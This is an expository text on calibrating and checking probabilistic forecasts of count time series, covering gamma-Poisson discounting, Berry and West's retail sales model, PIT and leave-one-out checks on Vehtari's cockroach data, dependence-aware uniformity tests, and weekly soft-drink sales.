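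*Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) gives the model of drift that makes this rule exact. The model multiplies the rate each day by a random factor η/δ, where η follows a Beta(δa, (1 − δ)a) distribution. The mean of η is δ, so the expected rate does not change. Multiplying a Gamma(a, b) rate by η gives Gamma(δa, b), and dividing by δ gives Gamma(δa, δb).

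Under this rule b settles at 1/(1 − δ), which is effectively the number of days of data behind the estimated rate, or 10 days for δ = 0.9 and 100 days for δ = 0.99. The estimate then follows simple exponential smoothing, in which the new estimate is δ times the old one plus (1 − δ) times the latest count. Triantafyllopoulos (2013), in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting*, uses a variant that raises the posterior density to the power δ. This preserves the most likely rate instead of the mean and, for δ = 0.9, turns Gamma(13, 3) into Gamma(11.8, 2.7).

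Discounting widens the forecast only a little. Once b has settled, the forecast variance is the mean divided by δ, so with δ = 0.99 it exceeds the Poisson variance by 1%. A variance three times the mean, as for item B, would require a δ of about a third. The memory would then be a day and a half, and the forecast would rise or fall sharply after each good or bad day.

To choose δ, a forecaster can run the model with several values and, for each value, multiply the probabilities the forecasts gave to the counts that occurred. She can then pick the value with the largest product, or average the forecasts with weights proportional to the products. Every probability in a product comes from a forecast made before its outcome, so this procedure uses Dawid's sequential loop to choose a model.

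Chen and colleagues found two weaknesses of a constant δ in their data, half-minute counts of visitors moving between 22 sections of the Fox News website. When counts are very low, discounting removes evidence faster than new data replace it. With δ = 0.9, an a of 2 falls to 0.24 after 20 periods with no visitors, and the forecast becomes a spike at zero with a long thin tail. They therefore move δ towards 1 when a is small. A constant δ also reacts slowly to sudden change. Their program compares each new count with the forecast and, when the evidence of change is strong enough, cuts the baseline discount factor, normally between 0.9 and 0.99, to 0.1 for one step. On the morning of 23 February 2015, a surge of visitors from the homepage to the world news section triggered this three times within a few minutes.

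### Berry and West's model

Berry and West model whether a product sells on a given day separately from how many units it sells, because a single drifting rate can't describe a product that sells nothing on half of all days and whose sales depend on its price. The product sells on day t with probability π_t. If it sells, the number of units is 1 + x_t, where x_t follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ_t. The 1 is added because a day with a sale must have at least one unit sold.

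In the binary part, the log odds, log(π_t / (1 − π_t)), are the sum of a level, a log-price effect and a day-of-week effect. In the Poisson part, log μ_t is a similar sum with its own coefficients, so a price cut can affect the chance of selling anything differently from the number of units sold when there is a sale. All coefficients drift, with discount factors of 0.999 in the binary part and 0.99 in the Poisson part. A day without a sale updates only the binary part, because it carries no information about how many units sell when any do.

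With so many coefficients, an exact posterior no longer has a formula, but the gamma-Poisson step still does most of the work. For the size of sales on day t, it goes as follows:

1. The current means and variances of the coefficients imply a mean f and a variance q for log μ_t.
2. Berry and West choose the gamma distribution whose logarithm has this mean and variance. The forecast of x_t is then negative binomial.
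3. After the sale they add x_t to the first gamma parameter and 1 to the second, exactly as above.
4. They translate the change in log μ_t back into changes in the coefficients, in larger steps for those that were more uncertain.

The binary part works the same way, with a beta distribution for π_t in place of the gamma. The method approximates the exact posterior but needs no lengthy simulation, so a retailer can run it separately for each of thousands of products. Lavine's *Bayesian Computation for Variable Selection and Multivariate Forecasting in Dynamic Models* introduced PyBATS, a Python package for models in this family.

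In the table of items A and B, item A sold on 47.7% of days and averaged 1.89 units on those days, so a version of the model without predictors or drift would have π = 0.477 and μ = 0.89. Its variance would be 1.3, compared with the observed 1.8. For item B, the same calculation gives a variance of 10.1, a third of the observed 30.2. The forecasts will be too narrow unless prices, weekdays and changes in level account for the other two thirds.

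### Forecasting a path of days

Berry and West used three weeks of data to set the priors, ran the model through a year, and then issued forecasts every day of the following year for the next 14 days. Each forecast consists of 5,000 simulated sales paths. To make one path, the program

1. draws a count for tomorrow from the one-day forecast,
2. treats this count as if it had really occurred and updates the model,
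3. lets the coefficients drift, draws a count for the day after, and updates again, and
4. continues to day 14, then returns to the real data to start the next path.

Updating the rate after each simulated day keeps the days of a path consistent with each other. With Gamma(13, 3) and no drift, suppose the draw for tomorrow is 8. The rate for the rest of that path becomes Gamma(21, 4), with a mean of 5.25 instead of 4.33, so the following days tend to be high too. If the program drew all 14 days separately from the original forecast, each day's distribution would still be correct, but the standard deviation of the total would be 9.0 instead of 18.5. The manager can also use the paths to estimate other quantities, such as the number of days without a sale or the chance that two weeks' demand exceeds the stock.

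### The general recipe

Most models have no convenient formula for the forecast, and the forecaster then simulates it:

1. Draw one set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a count from the model with those values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and use the simulated counts as the predictive distribution.

The share of simulated counts at or below y estimates P(y), which is all that a PIT value or a prediction interval requires. For Gamma(13, 3), the first three draws of λ might be 3.1, 5.6 and 4.4, and the simulated counts 2, 7 and 4. With many draws, the distribution of the counts approaches the negative binomial distribution derived above. If the forecaster instead simulated every count from the average of the λ draws, she would get the plug-in forecast.

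With 5,000 simulated counts, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.7 percentage points, which is accurate enough for the middle of the distribution. The tails are harder to estimate because a count with a true probability of 1 in 5,000 is missing from 37% of such samples. If that count then occurs, its PIT interval has zero length. Averaging the model's exact probabilities for each count over the parameter draws avoids this problem. It requires no simulated counts, and the average is never exactly zero if the model allows the count.

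The remaining difficulty is obtaining the draws. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Aktekin and colleagues point out that the forecaster has to rerun MCMC whenever a new count arrives. They instead keep a large set of draws and resample them after each observation, favouring those that gave the observation a higher probability. They needed simulation because their model has several series, such as the weekly purchases of different households, each with its own unknown rate and all subject to the same changing economic conditions. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, used a faster approximation to the posterior for groups of supply-chain series.

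The recipe also covers autoregressive count models, in which the next count depends directly on earlier counts. In the integer-valued autoregressive (INAR) model, each of last week's cases carries over into this week with probability c, and a Poisson number of new cases with mean m is added. If last week had 4 cases and a posterior draw is c = 0.5 and m = 1, the program simulates how many of the 4 carry over and adds a Poisson count with mean 1. It repeats this for each draw. In the INGARCH model, the count is Poisson with rate λ_t = ω + αy_(t−1) + βλ_(t−1), where y_(t−1) is the previous count and λ_(t−1) the previous rate. For each posterior draw of ω, α and β, the program computes the rate and simulates a count from it. To forecast several weeks ahead, it uses each simulated count as the previous count for the following week and keeps the same parameter draw along the whole path.

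### Checking the forecasts for items A and B

Berry and West made three checks on the year of forecasts, all on days not yet used to fit the model. They first checked coverage, or how often the outcome fell within the set of most probable counts that holds a stated probability. Coverage was slightly too high for item A. The one-day-ahead 50% intervals contained about 57% of the outcomes, a gap that chance would rarely produce in a year of forecasts.

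For a product that sells this rarely, though, even perfect forecasts would exceed 50%, because an interval has to include whole counts. On an average day, item A has a 52% chance of no sale, so an interval containing only zero already has a 52% probability. On a busier day with a 60% chance of a sale, zero has a 40% probability, so the interval must also include one unit, which raises its probability to about 65%. An average of 57% is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts for item A were too wide.

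For item B the intervals contained too few outcomes at all three horizons that Berry and West plotted, 1, 7 and 14 days.

The randomised PIT avoids the problem with whole counts. Berry and West sorted the PIT values for the one-day forecasts and plotted them against the values expected from a uniform distribution, so good forecasts give points along the diagonal. Forecasts that are too narrow push the PIT values towards 0 and 1, so the points fall below the diagonal on the left and rise above it on the right. In the simulation, 29% of the PIT values for the narrow Poisson forecast lay below 0.1, so its curve would be only 0.1 high at 0.29 on the horizontal axis. The points for item A followed the diagonal closely, which supports the view that its high coverage came from the discreteness of the counts. The points for item B departed clearly from the diagonal, in the pattern expected when forecasts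 have too little probability in their tails.

The last check compared the forecast probability of at least one sale with how often sales occurred. Berry and West sorted the days into bins by forecast probability and computed the share of days with a sale in each. For item A, the probabilities ranged from 30% to 80%, and the observed shares agreed well with them in ten bins. With about 36 days per bin, however, an observed share can differ from the true one by about 16 percentage points through chance alone, so the check would catch only large errors. For item B, with probabilities between 90% and 100%, there was no obvious fault either, but the check was even less informative because a year has only about six days without a sale if 1.6% of days are empty.

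### Why item B was under-covered, and what random effects changed

The checks show that the model for item B predicts the size of sales poorly. On some days the item sold more than 40 units, over four times its average, and neither price nor weekday predicted these peaks well enough. Given μ_t, the variance of the Poisson part is μ_t, and uncertainty about the slowly drifting coefficients adds little to it.

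To widen the forecasts, Berry and West added a daily random effect to log μ_t, with mean zero and independent across days. They set its size with a factor ρ between 0 and 1, which raises the variance of log μ_t from q to q/ρ. If m is the forecast mean of x_t, the forecast variance becomes approximately m(1 + mq/ρ), and the mean stays the same.

When m = 9 and q = 0.03, the variance is 11.4 without random effects. Adding them with ρ = 0.2, the value Berry and West chose for item B, raises the variance to 21.2 and the chance of selling 21 or more units from 0.4% to 2.6%. The increase in variance grows with the square of the mean, so it is largest on busy days.

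Random effects also limit how much a surprising count changes the other estimates. After an unexpectedly high count, the estimate of log μ_t for that day rises, but only a share ρ of the rise passes into the level, price and weekday effects. With ρ = 0.2, the other four fifths apply to that day alone and do not carry over to the next. Discounting mixes this one-day variation with lasting changes in the effects. Random effects separate the two, so the forecasts can be wide without the estimated effects following noise.

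In the new forecasts for item B, coverage came close to the stated probabilities, and the PIT values lay much closer to the diagonal. The comparison is fair because Berry and West chose ρ by trying different values on the first year and measured the result on the second. They describe the random effects as accounting for some of the missing spread, but the forecasts probably still give too little probability to the most extreme days. In the illustration above, the chance of selling 41 or more units in a day is still only about 1 in 90,000, unless a low price or a busy weekday raises the expected level. A few such days in a year hardly affect coverage or a PIT plot, even though those are the days when the store runs out of stock.

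Part of the excess variation arises because customers often buy several packets at once, as Berry, Helman and West (2018) observe in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*. If the number of customers who buy the product is Poisson with mean 10, and each independently takes one packet or two with equal probability, average sales are 15 but their variance is 10 × (½ × 1² + ½ × 2²) = 25. A model of total sales can represent this only as overdispersion. Berry, Helman and West had data on individual purchases, so they could forecast the number of customers and the number of packets per customer separately.

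Over more than 320 days of forecasts ending in mid-2017, the resulting intervals for three spaghetti products had coverage close to the stated level. The largest reported gaps were about five or six percentage points. The 65% one-day intervals contained about 60% of outcomes for the busiest product and 71% for the slowest. The PIT values were nearly uniform, although these forecasts used no random effects. The products and years differ from those of the earlier study, so these results don't show that splitting up the purchases would have fixed the forecasts for item B. They do suggest that random effects partly account for variation that better data would explain. Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) later applied the approach to the purchases of single households in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*.

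Forecast intervals can have good coverage over a year but poor coverage in some fortnights. On 20 March 2017, Berry and colleagues forecast the next 14 days for each product, and the 50% intervals contained 7, 11 and 8 of the 14 outcomes. On 25 April the forecasts were somewhat too high, and the intervals contained 2, 4 and 5. An error in the estimated level affects the whole path, so 14 days from one forecast amount to far fewer than 14 separate tests.

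### Borrowing the weekly pattern from other products

The weekday effect is hard to estimate for a product that sells once or twice a day. Berry and West therefore estimated it from the store's total spaghetti sales, where it is clearer, and used simulated values of it in the models of the individual products. Each product could respond to the shared pattern more or less strongly than the total did.

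They compared forecasts with and without the shared pattern for four products over 100 days. One of their measures was the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast CDF and the outcome's CDF, a step from 0 to 1 at the observed count. The score measures both calibration and sharpness, and lower is better. For a day without sales, the Poisson forecast with mean 1 scores 0.48 and the negative binomial with the same mean and k = 1 scores 0.33.

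Averaged over the 14 horizons, the shared pattern lowered the score by 7% for a product that sold 9.5 units a day, 7% for one that sold about three, 11% for one that sold about two, and 3% for item F, which sold nothing on 91% of days. These figures overstate how well both methods would forecast in practice, because Berry and West report only the best result from four values of ρ for each product, measure and horizon, and a forecaster could not know the best value in advance.

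The average absolute error of the median forecast did not improve for item F. Both models assigned a probability above one half to zero sales every day, so their median forecasts were always zero.

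## Cockroach counts in apartments: checking a model on data it was fitted to

Berry and West evaluated their sales forecasts on days they had not yet used to fit the model. Many analysts have too little data to hold any out, so they fit a Bayesian model to all their data and check the model against the same data. Vehtari's (2017) *Roaches cross-validation case study* gives an example in which this check is misleading. The cockroach counts aren't a time series, but the same problem arises when an analyst fits a model to a whole series and checks it against that series.

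The data come from a pest control experiment in 262 city apartments, about 60% of which received the treatment. The outcome is the number of cockroaches trapped in each apartment afterwards. The predictors are the square root of the number trapped beforehand, whether the apartment was treated, and whether the building is restricted to elderly residents. The traps stayed out for different numbers of days, so the model treats the expected count as proportional to trapping time.

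The first six apartments in the file have counts of 153, 127, 7, 7, 0 and 0. Of all 262 counts, 94 are zero, or 36%. (Vehtari gives 64%, which is the share of apartments with at least one cockroach.)

### Four models for the same counts

Vehtari starts with a Poisson regression, in which the logarithm of the expected count is a sum of the effects of three predictors. The model fits poorly, even though its posterior puts all three effects clearly away from zero, which seems like strong evidence that they matter. Counts simulated from the fitted model are far less spread out than the real ones, and *graphical ppcs*, a guide to the plotting package bayesplot, shows that they include too few zeros. The misfit is so plain that Vehtari doesn't draw a PIT plot.

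The estimated treatment effect is much closer to zero in a negative binomial regression than in the Poisson model, and the effect of elderly residents could be positive or negative. The Poisson model understated the uncertainty in both effects because it assumed too small a variance. The negative binomial model passes the rootogram check and its PIT values look uniform, although the bayesplot guide notes that it occasionally predicts counts that are far too large.

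The third model uses the Poisson distribution again but gives each apartment its own deviation from the expected log count. These deviations follow a normal distribution with an estimated spread, much like the daily random effects in Berry and West's sales model. The model has 267 parameters for 262 counts. Its simulated data match the real data almost perfectly, but too many of its PIT values lie near 1/2.

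Vehtari's last model is a zero-inflated negative binomial. It adds a probability that an apartment's traps contain no cockroaches regardless of the negative binomial part, and this probability depends on the same predictors.

### Three PIT values for one count

The clustering near 1/2 comes from the way Vehtari computed those PIT values. A Bayesian model can produce three different ones for the same count, depending on which data the posterior has seen:

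- The *posterior PIT value* uses the posterior given all the data, including the count itself.
- The *leave-one-out (LOO) PIT value* uses the posterior given every count except this one.
- The *sequential PIT value* uses the posterior given only the counts that came earlier, so it needs data with an order in time.

For whole-number outcomes, each of these is again an interval from P(y − 1) to P(y), or a random point in it.

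The posterior PIT value uses each count twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. To see the effect, suppose that cockroach rates differ between apartments and follow a Gamma(1, 0.1) distribution, with a mean of 10. For an apartment whose count the model hasn't seen, the predictive distribution is negative binomial with mean 10 and k = 1. After a count of y, the rate for that apartment has the posterior Gamma(1 + y, 1.1), by the update rule from the sales example, and the predictive distribution moves towards y:

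| Count | Interval without the apartment's own count | Interval with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.9999 to 1 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

In this example, the model gives a count of 100 or more a probability of about 1 in 14,000 before it is fitted to that count, so observing one is strong evidence that the assumed distribution of rates is wrong. After fitting, the count's PIT interval lies around 0.74, which is unremarkable. The same happens to every extreme count, so the model can have a badly wrong distribution of rates and still produce no PIT values near 0 or 1.

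The PIT values are pulled strongly towards 1/2 here because each rate depends on a single count. In the negative binomial regression, 262 counts share five parameters, so leaving one out barely changes the posterior. As Vehtari expected, the posterior and LOO versions of the PIT plot look much the same for that model.

### Leaving each apartment out

An exact LOO check requires 262 separate fits, but importance sampling usually avoids them by reweighting the parameter draws from a single fit to all the data. To predict apartment i, the analyst weights each draw θ by 1/p(y_i | θ), where p(y_i | θ) is the probability of the apartment's count under that draw. These weights cancel the count's influence on the posterior, so the LOO value of P(y_i) is the weighted average, over the draws, of the CDF at y_i.

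The method fails if a few draws carry nearly all the weight. The version Vehtari uses, Pareto smoothed importance sampling, fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights, replaces them with smoother values, and reports the shape parameter k of that distribution. The result is unreliable if k is above 0.7.

For the model with a deviation for every apartment, k exceeded 0.7 for 208 of the 262 apartments. This is because, as the table above shows, the draws of the rate after a count of 100 lie around 92, while the LOO posterior would mostly put the rate near 10 or below, where there are no draws to reweight. Vehtari solved this by averaging numerically over each apartment's deviation instead of using its draws. All values of k were then good, and so was the LOO-PIT plot.

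Ignoring the warnings would have led to the wrong model choice. Vehtari compares models by their LOO log score, the sum of the log probabilities a model gives to each count when fitted to all the others. The faulty weights put the model with individual deviations 276 units ahead of the negative binomial, with a standard error of 18. The corrected calculation reduced the lead to 3.6 units, with a standard error of 7.7, which is no evidence of a difference.

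The *effective number of parameters*, p_loo, measures how much the log score drops when the model no longer sees the count it has to predict. For a simple model that fits well, it is close to the actual number of parameters. Vehtari's results are:

| Model | Parameters | p_loo | LOO log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 271.5 | −5,478 |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 8.5 | −882 |
| Poisson with individual deviations | 267 | 4.6 | −878 |
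| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 9 | 10.2 | −859 |

A p_loo of 271.5 for a model with four parameters is another sign that the Poisson model is badly wrong. The 4.6 in the third row comes from the corrected calculation, which averages over the deviations. Before the correction, p_loo was 167.7. The scores imply that the fitted model gave the counts it was fitted to a geometric mean probability of about 17%, compared with 3.5% for counts it hadn't seen.

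### A fault that the PIT plot missed

The LOO-PIT plots for the negative binomial and zero-inflated models both looked good, but the zero-inflated model's log score is higher by 22.9 units, more than three times the standard error of 7.0. The models differ in their predicted probabilities of catching any cockroaches. Vehtari checks these probabilities much as Berry and West checked the chance of a sale, except that an algorithm chooses the groups so that the observed share of nonzero counts never falls as the predicted probability rises.

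The negative binomial model's results fell outside the range expected from a calibrated model, and the zero-inflated model did clearly better. Säilynoja and colleagues, who use the same data in their recommendations for visual checks, show that the negative binomial model overestimates the chance of cockroaches in apartments that had very few before the experiment, and in treated apartments that had low to medium counts before it.

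A PIT plot can easily miss this, because opposite errors in different groups of apartments offset each other. More than a third of the counts are zero, so it makes sense to check the predicted probability of zero directly.

The fault had little effect on the practical conclusion. All the models estimated that the treatment reduces the number of cockroaches, though the Poisson model did so with far too much certainty. Vehtari thinks the choice between the two negative binomial models would probably not have changed a decision.

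### Bands for the whole PIT curve

Vehtari's PIT plots show the empirical CDF instead of a histogram. The CDF gives the share of PIT values at or below each z between 0 and 1. If the values are uniform, the curve stays close to the diagonal. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) worked out how far the curve can deviate from the diagonal by chance in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*.

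At a single point the answer is simple. If n PIT values are independent and uniform, the number at or below z has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability z. With 262 values, the curve at z = 0.5 should lie between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases. But the curve passes through many points, and the chance that it leaves its 95% interval at one or more of them is much higher than 5%. Simultaneous bands allow for this, so that the whole curve stays inside 95% of the time. One way to build them is by simulation:

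1. Draw thousands of samples of n uniform values.
2. For each sample, find the point where its curve is most surprising under the binomial distribution, and record the two-sided tail probability there.
3. Let γ be the value that only 5% of these recorded probabilities fall below.
4. At every point, draw the interval that leaves out a probability of γ/2 on each side.

A faster method computes the exact chance of staying inside the bands, moving from one point to the next. For 250 values, it cut computing time from 10 seconds to 0.6.

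The bands don't require a choice of bins. In one example, a histogram of the same 250 values stayed within its limits with 20 bins but not with 50. The shapes are easier to see after subtracting the diagonal from the curve. Forecasts that are too low put the curve below zero, and forecasts that are too high put it above. Forecasts that are too narrow make the curve rise steeply at both ends and fall in the middle. Posterior PIT values crowded around 1/2 make it fall at both ends and rise in the middle, which looks like an S on the original scale.

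The bands assume continuous outcomes, so counts need the randomised PIT first. They also assume independent PIT values. According to the 2021 paper, using the bands with LOO-PIT values needed further research because these values are exactly uniform only in large samples.

### Why leave-one-out values depend on each other

*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) examines the assumption that PIT values are independent. The LOO posterior for apartment 1 uses the count from apartment 2, and vice versa, so the two PIT values can't be independent.

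The effect is easiest to see with a continuous outcome. Suppose 20 measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance 1, and the prior on the mean is flat. The leave-one-out (LOO) forecast for one measurement is centred on the average of the other 19. Its error is 20/19 times the difference between the measurement and the average of all 20. These differences add up to zero in every sample, so the 20 LOO errors do too.

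Each PIT value is exactly uniform on its own, but the values are not independent. If some are high, others must be low, and any two errors have a correlation of −1/19. The PIT values are therefore spread more evenly than independent uniform values would be, and their curve stays closer to the diagonal. As a result, a test that assumes independence rejects correct models less often than its stated rate and misses faults it should find.

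Here, estimating one parameter fixed one sum. A regression with p coefficients fixes p weighted sums of the errors, so the effect grows with the number of parameters relative to n. Tesso and Vehtari derive this for general models with a large-sample approximation. They show that the covariance between two PIT values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the dependence spans as many directions as the model has parameters. For Bayesian models, they use p_loo instead of the number of parameters. If p_loo/n is close to zero, the dependence is negligible, and the posterior and LOO PIT values nearly agree.

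Their covariance formula holds fixed the part of each PIT value that depends directly on its own outcome. In the example of 20 measurements, the formula therefore gives a correlation of about the right size but with a positive sign, while the full correlation is negative. Only a negative correlation explains why the tests reject too rarely.

For the negative binomial model of the cockroach counts, p_loo/n is 8.5/262, or 3%, so the bands are nearly right. A later version of the analysis, *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, instead makes the PIT plots with a method for correlated values and reaches the same conclusions about that model and the one with individual deviations.

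### A test that allows for dependence

Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests, each of which combines many p-values. PRIT-C, the rank-based test, is for PIT values estimated as the share of simulated outcomes at or below the observed one, which can therefore take only certain values. At each of n points z, it counts the PIT values at or below z and computes a two-sided p-value from the binomial distribution, which the bands also use.

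To combine the p-values, the test converts each p-value p into tan((0.5 − p)π) and averages the results to get T. The overall p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. If p is uniform, its converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that one very large value dominates the average whether or not the others are correlated with it. The upper tail of T is therefore close to that of a Cauchy distribution under any correlation, and the overall p-value is accurate when it is small.

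Suppose there are 20 PIT values, of which 10 lie at or below 0.25, 12 at or below 0.5, and 17 at or below 0.75. The expected numbers are 5, 10 and 15. The three p-values are 0.028, 0.50 and 0.45, and the transformed values are 11.5, −0.01 and 0.16. Their average is 3.87, which gives an overall p-value of 0.08. This example uses three points, but the real test would use 20. A p-value close to 1 becomes a large negative number and can cancel real evidence at other points. A variant that drops p-values above 0.5 from the sum avoids this, and it always had slightly more power in the experiments.

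POT-C works the same way but uses beta distributions to check whether the smallest PIT value, the second smallest and so on lie where they should. It needs continuous values, so for count outcomes Tesso and Vehtari apply it to randomised PIT values. The third test, PIET-C, transforms each value u with the inverse CDF of some continuous distribution and computes a two-sided p-value from the result. The transformation cancels out, which leaves p = 2 min(u, 1 − u). PIET-C is therefore sensitive only to values very close to 0 or 1 and can't detect a cluster around 1/2.

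### How often the tests reject a correct model

The main experiment measured false alarms. Tesso and Vehtari simulated continuous data in 50 groups, fitted a suitable model with group effects and a flexible curve, and tested the LOO-PIT values at the 5% level. They repeated this 5,000 times per setting. The more basis functions the curve has, the more flexible the model. The percentages of rejections in four of the settings, alongside two standard tests that assume independence, were:

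| Basis functions | Observations | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | PRIT-C | POT-C | PIET-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 750 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 48 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, almost never rejected the model. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, had a rejection rate closer to 5% as the data grew. PRIT-C and POT-C also rejected far too rarely when the model was flexible for the amount of data. Their method of combining p-values allows for correlation among them, but each p-value still comes from a binomial or beta distribution that assumes independence and overstates the spread. Only PIET-C, which requires just that each individual value be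 uniform, kept a rejection rate near 5% throughout.

A test that rarely raises false alarms can still be useful if it detects real faults. In further simulations with 50 groups of five observations, Tesso and Vehtari fitted binomial models to overdispersed binomial data and Poisson models to negative binomial counts. Their tests generally detected the misfit more often than methods that check the model with single draws from the posterior. However, PIET-C lost its advantage in the binomial case, probably because of the randomisation.

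All the tests did poorly when the model's tails were too heavy, and the power of the new tests fell to zero. This is a serious weakness for forecasters, because the tests can fail to reject forecasts that are too wide.

They recommend POT-C as the default for LOO-PIT values and PIET-C for faults in the tails. PRIT-C is designed for rank-based PIT values, but importance sampling weights make these values nearly continuous, and PRIT-C is then weaker than POT-C.

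### Why a time series needs another check

In a time series, a leave-one-out check uses later counts to help predict earlier ones, which can hide a sudden change. Suppose weekly cases are 5, 5, 20, 20 and 20. After the second week, a forecaster would expect about 5 cases in the third, and under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 3 million. In a leave-one-out check, a model that interpolates between the neighbouring weeks expects 12.5 cases in the third week, which raises the chance to 3% and makes the jump look only mildly unusual.

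Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, therefore predict each observation only from earlier ones. This is Dawid's sequential loop applied to data the analyst already has. In their simulations, the leave-one-out (LOO) score was too optimistic for every model except one with a constant mean and no dependence over time, and it was most optimistic for series with a trend.

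The sequential values also avoid the dependence that Tesso and Vehtari describe, because one-step-ahead PIT values from a correct model are independent. They are independent in the example of the 20 normal measurements even though the forecaster has to estimate the mean, so the ordinary bands are valid there.

The drawback is the computing time. With 200 observations, the first 25 of which are used only to start the model, an exact check needs 175 fits. If each MCMC run takes five minutes, the check takes more than 14 hours per model.

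Importance sampling shortens this too. Suppose the last full fit used weeks 1 to 50:

1. To forecast week 52, the program needs the posterior after 51 weeks. It keeps the draws from the last fit and weights each by the probability that it gave to the count in week 51.
2. It averages the forecast CDFs of the draws with these weights. The value at the count that occurred in week 52 is the sequential PIT value.
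3. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the count in week 52 and moves on to week 53.
4. As the weeks go by, fewer and fewer draws carry most of the weight. Once the Pareto shape parameter k exceeds 0.7, the program fits the model again to all the data up to that week and starts afresh with equal weights.

Bürkner and colleagues tested the method on the log score instead of PIT values, but the weights are the same for both. In their simulations with series of 200 observations, the program had to refit the model at no more than 3% of them, about five times instead of 175. The method also works backwards, starting from the fit to the whole series and removing observations, but this required refits at up to 18% of observations and was no more accurate. Removing data widens the posterior, and the existing draws may not reach the regions it then covers.

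Their two real series are not counts, but they show how few refits the shortcut needs. For the yearly water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972, it needed three refits for 78 forecasts. Its log score was −93.6, compared with −93.5 for the exact calculation and −88.9 for the LOO check. For the yearly date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, it needed six refits for 727 forecasts. Its log score was −2,344.9, compared with −2,345.7 for the exact calculation and −2,340.3 for the LOO check. Overall, the shortcut was roughly 25 to 100 times faster than refitting every time.

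The approximation was less accurate for individual forecasts four years ahead, especially for Lake Huron, where a few forecasts differed considerably from the exact ones. A leave-future-out check also reduces the data available for checking. The Lake Huron analysis used its first 20 years to get the model started, and doing the same with only 25 yearly counts would leave five PIT values.

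## Weekly soft-drink sales: chance variation in a short series

Two years of weekly data give about a hundred PIT values, and a histogram of so few values has bars of unequal height even when every forecast is right. *Count Time Series Modeling with Gaussian Copulas* (Jia, Kechagias and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a series of this length, the weekly sales of one soft drink in one store of Dominick's Finer Foods, a former Chicago supermarket chain. The series covers 104 weeks from 10 September 1989. The analysis is classical rather than Bayesian, so it uses plug-in forecasts. The paper first appeared in 2018 and was later retitled *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series*.

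### Two fits to the same 104 weeks

The sales are overdispersed and rise in weeks with a "buy one get one free" offer. Sales in consecutive weeks are also negatively correlated, which the INAR model can't reproduce. Jia and colleagues therefore start from a hidden series of normally distributed values, each of which depends on the previous three, and turn it into counts by inverting the PIT. The standard normal CDF converts each hidden value into a number between 0 and 1, and the week's count is the one whose interval of cumulative probability contains that number. For example, a hidden value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, which gives a count of 11 units in a week without an offer.

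They fitted this model with two count distributions, the negative binomial and the generalised Poisson, both of which allow the variance to exceed the mean. The negative binomial fit has a mean of 9.6 units in ordinary weeks and 26.4 in weeks with an offer, with standard deviations of about 11 and 30. The generalised Poisson fit has similar means, and its standard deviation is the same in ordinary weeks but about 44 in weeks with an offer. It also gives a lower chance of selling nothing in an ordinary week, 9% against 12%, if one ignores the contribution of previous weeks.

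Jia and colleagues drew a non-randomised PIT histogram with ten bars for each fit. Most bars for the negative binomial were close to 0.1, and the generalised Poisson histogram had "somewhat more pronounced peaks and valleys". The likelihood separates the two fits much more clearly. The AICc, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, was 721.7 for the negative binomial and 741.2 for the generalised Poisson. Both models have six parameters, so the gap means the negative binomial gives the observed series a probability about 17,000 times higher. Over 104 weeks, this averages only about 10% more probability per week, which is hard to see in a histogram.

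### How uneven the histogram of a good forecast is

Suppose a forecaster has 100 independent PIT values from perfect forecasts of a continuous outcome and plots them in a histogram with ten equal bins. Each value falls in a given bin with probability 0.1, so the number in the bin has a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A count from 4 to 16 is ordinary for a single bin, but in about a quarter of such histograms at least one count falls outside that range. The tallest bar typically holds about 15 values and the shortest about 5, so one is usually nearly three times as high as the other.

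This noise can hide real faults. In the simulation with 200 counts, the forecast with k = 1 was too wide, and its long-run bars ranged from 0.049 to 0.136. With 100 observations, the expected number of values per bar would range from 5 to 14, all of which look ordinary. With 400 observations, the first bar would hold about 20 values instead of 40, more than three standard deviations too few. The too-narrow Poisson forecast in the same simulation is much easier to catch, because its first bar is expected to hold 29 of 100 values.

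To measure how much the bar heights vary by chance, Jia and colleagues generated 500 samples of 104 uniform values and recorded the heights. Depending on the bar, the 5th percentile was between 0.048 and 0.058 (5 or 6 weeks) and the 95th was between 0.145 and 0.154 (15 or 16 weeks). They concluded that uniformity is plausible because all the bars of the negative binomial histogram lay between these percentiles.

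This is reasonable, but such limits are designed to leave out up to one bar in ten, so even a perfect forecast will often have a bar outside them. The experiment also used uniform values, whereas the histogram it was meant to calibrate was built by spreading each count over an interval.

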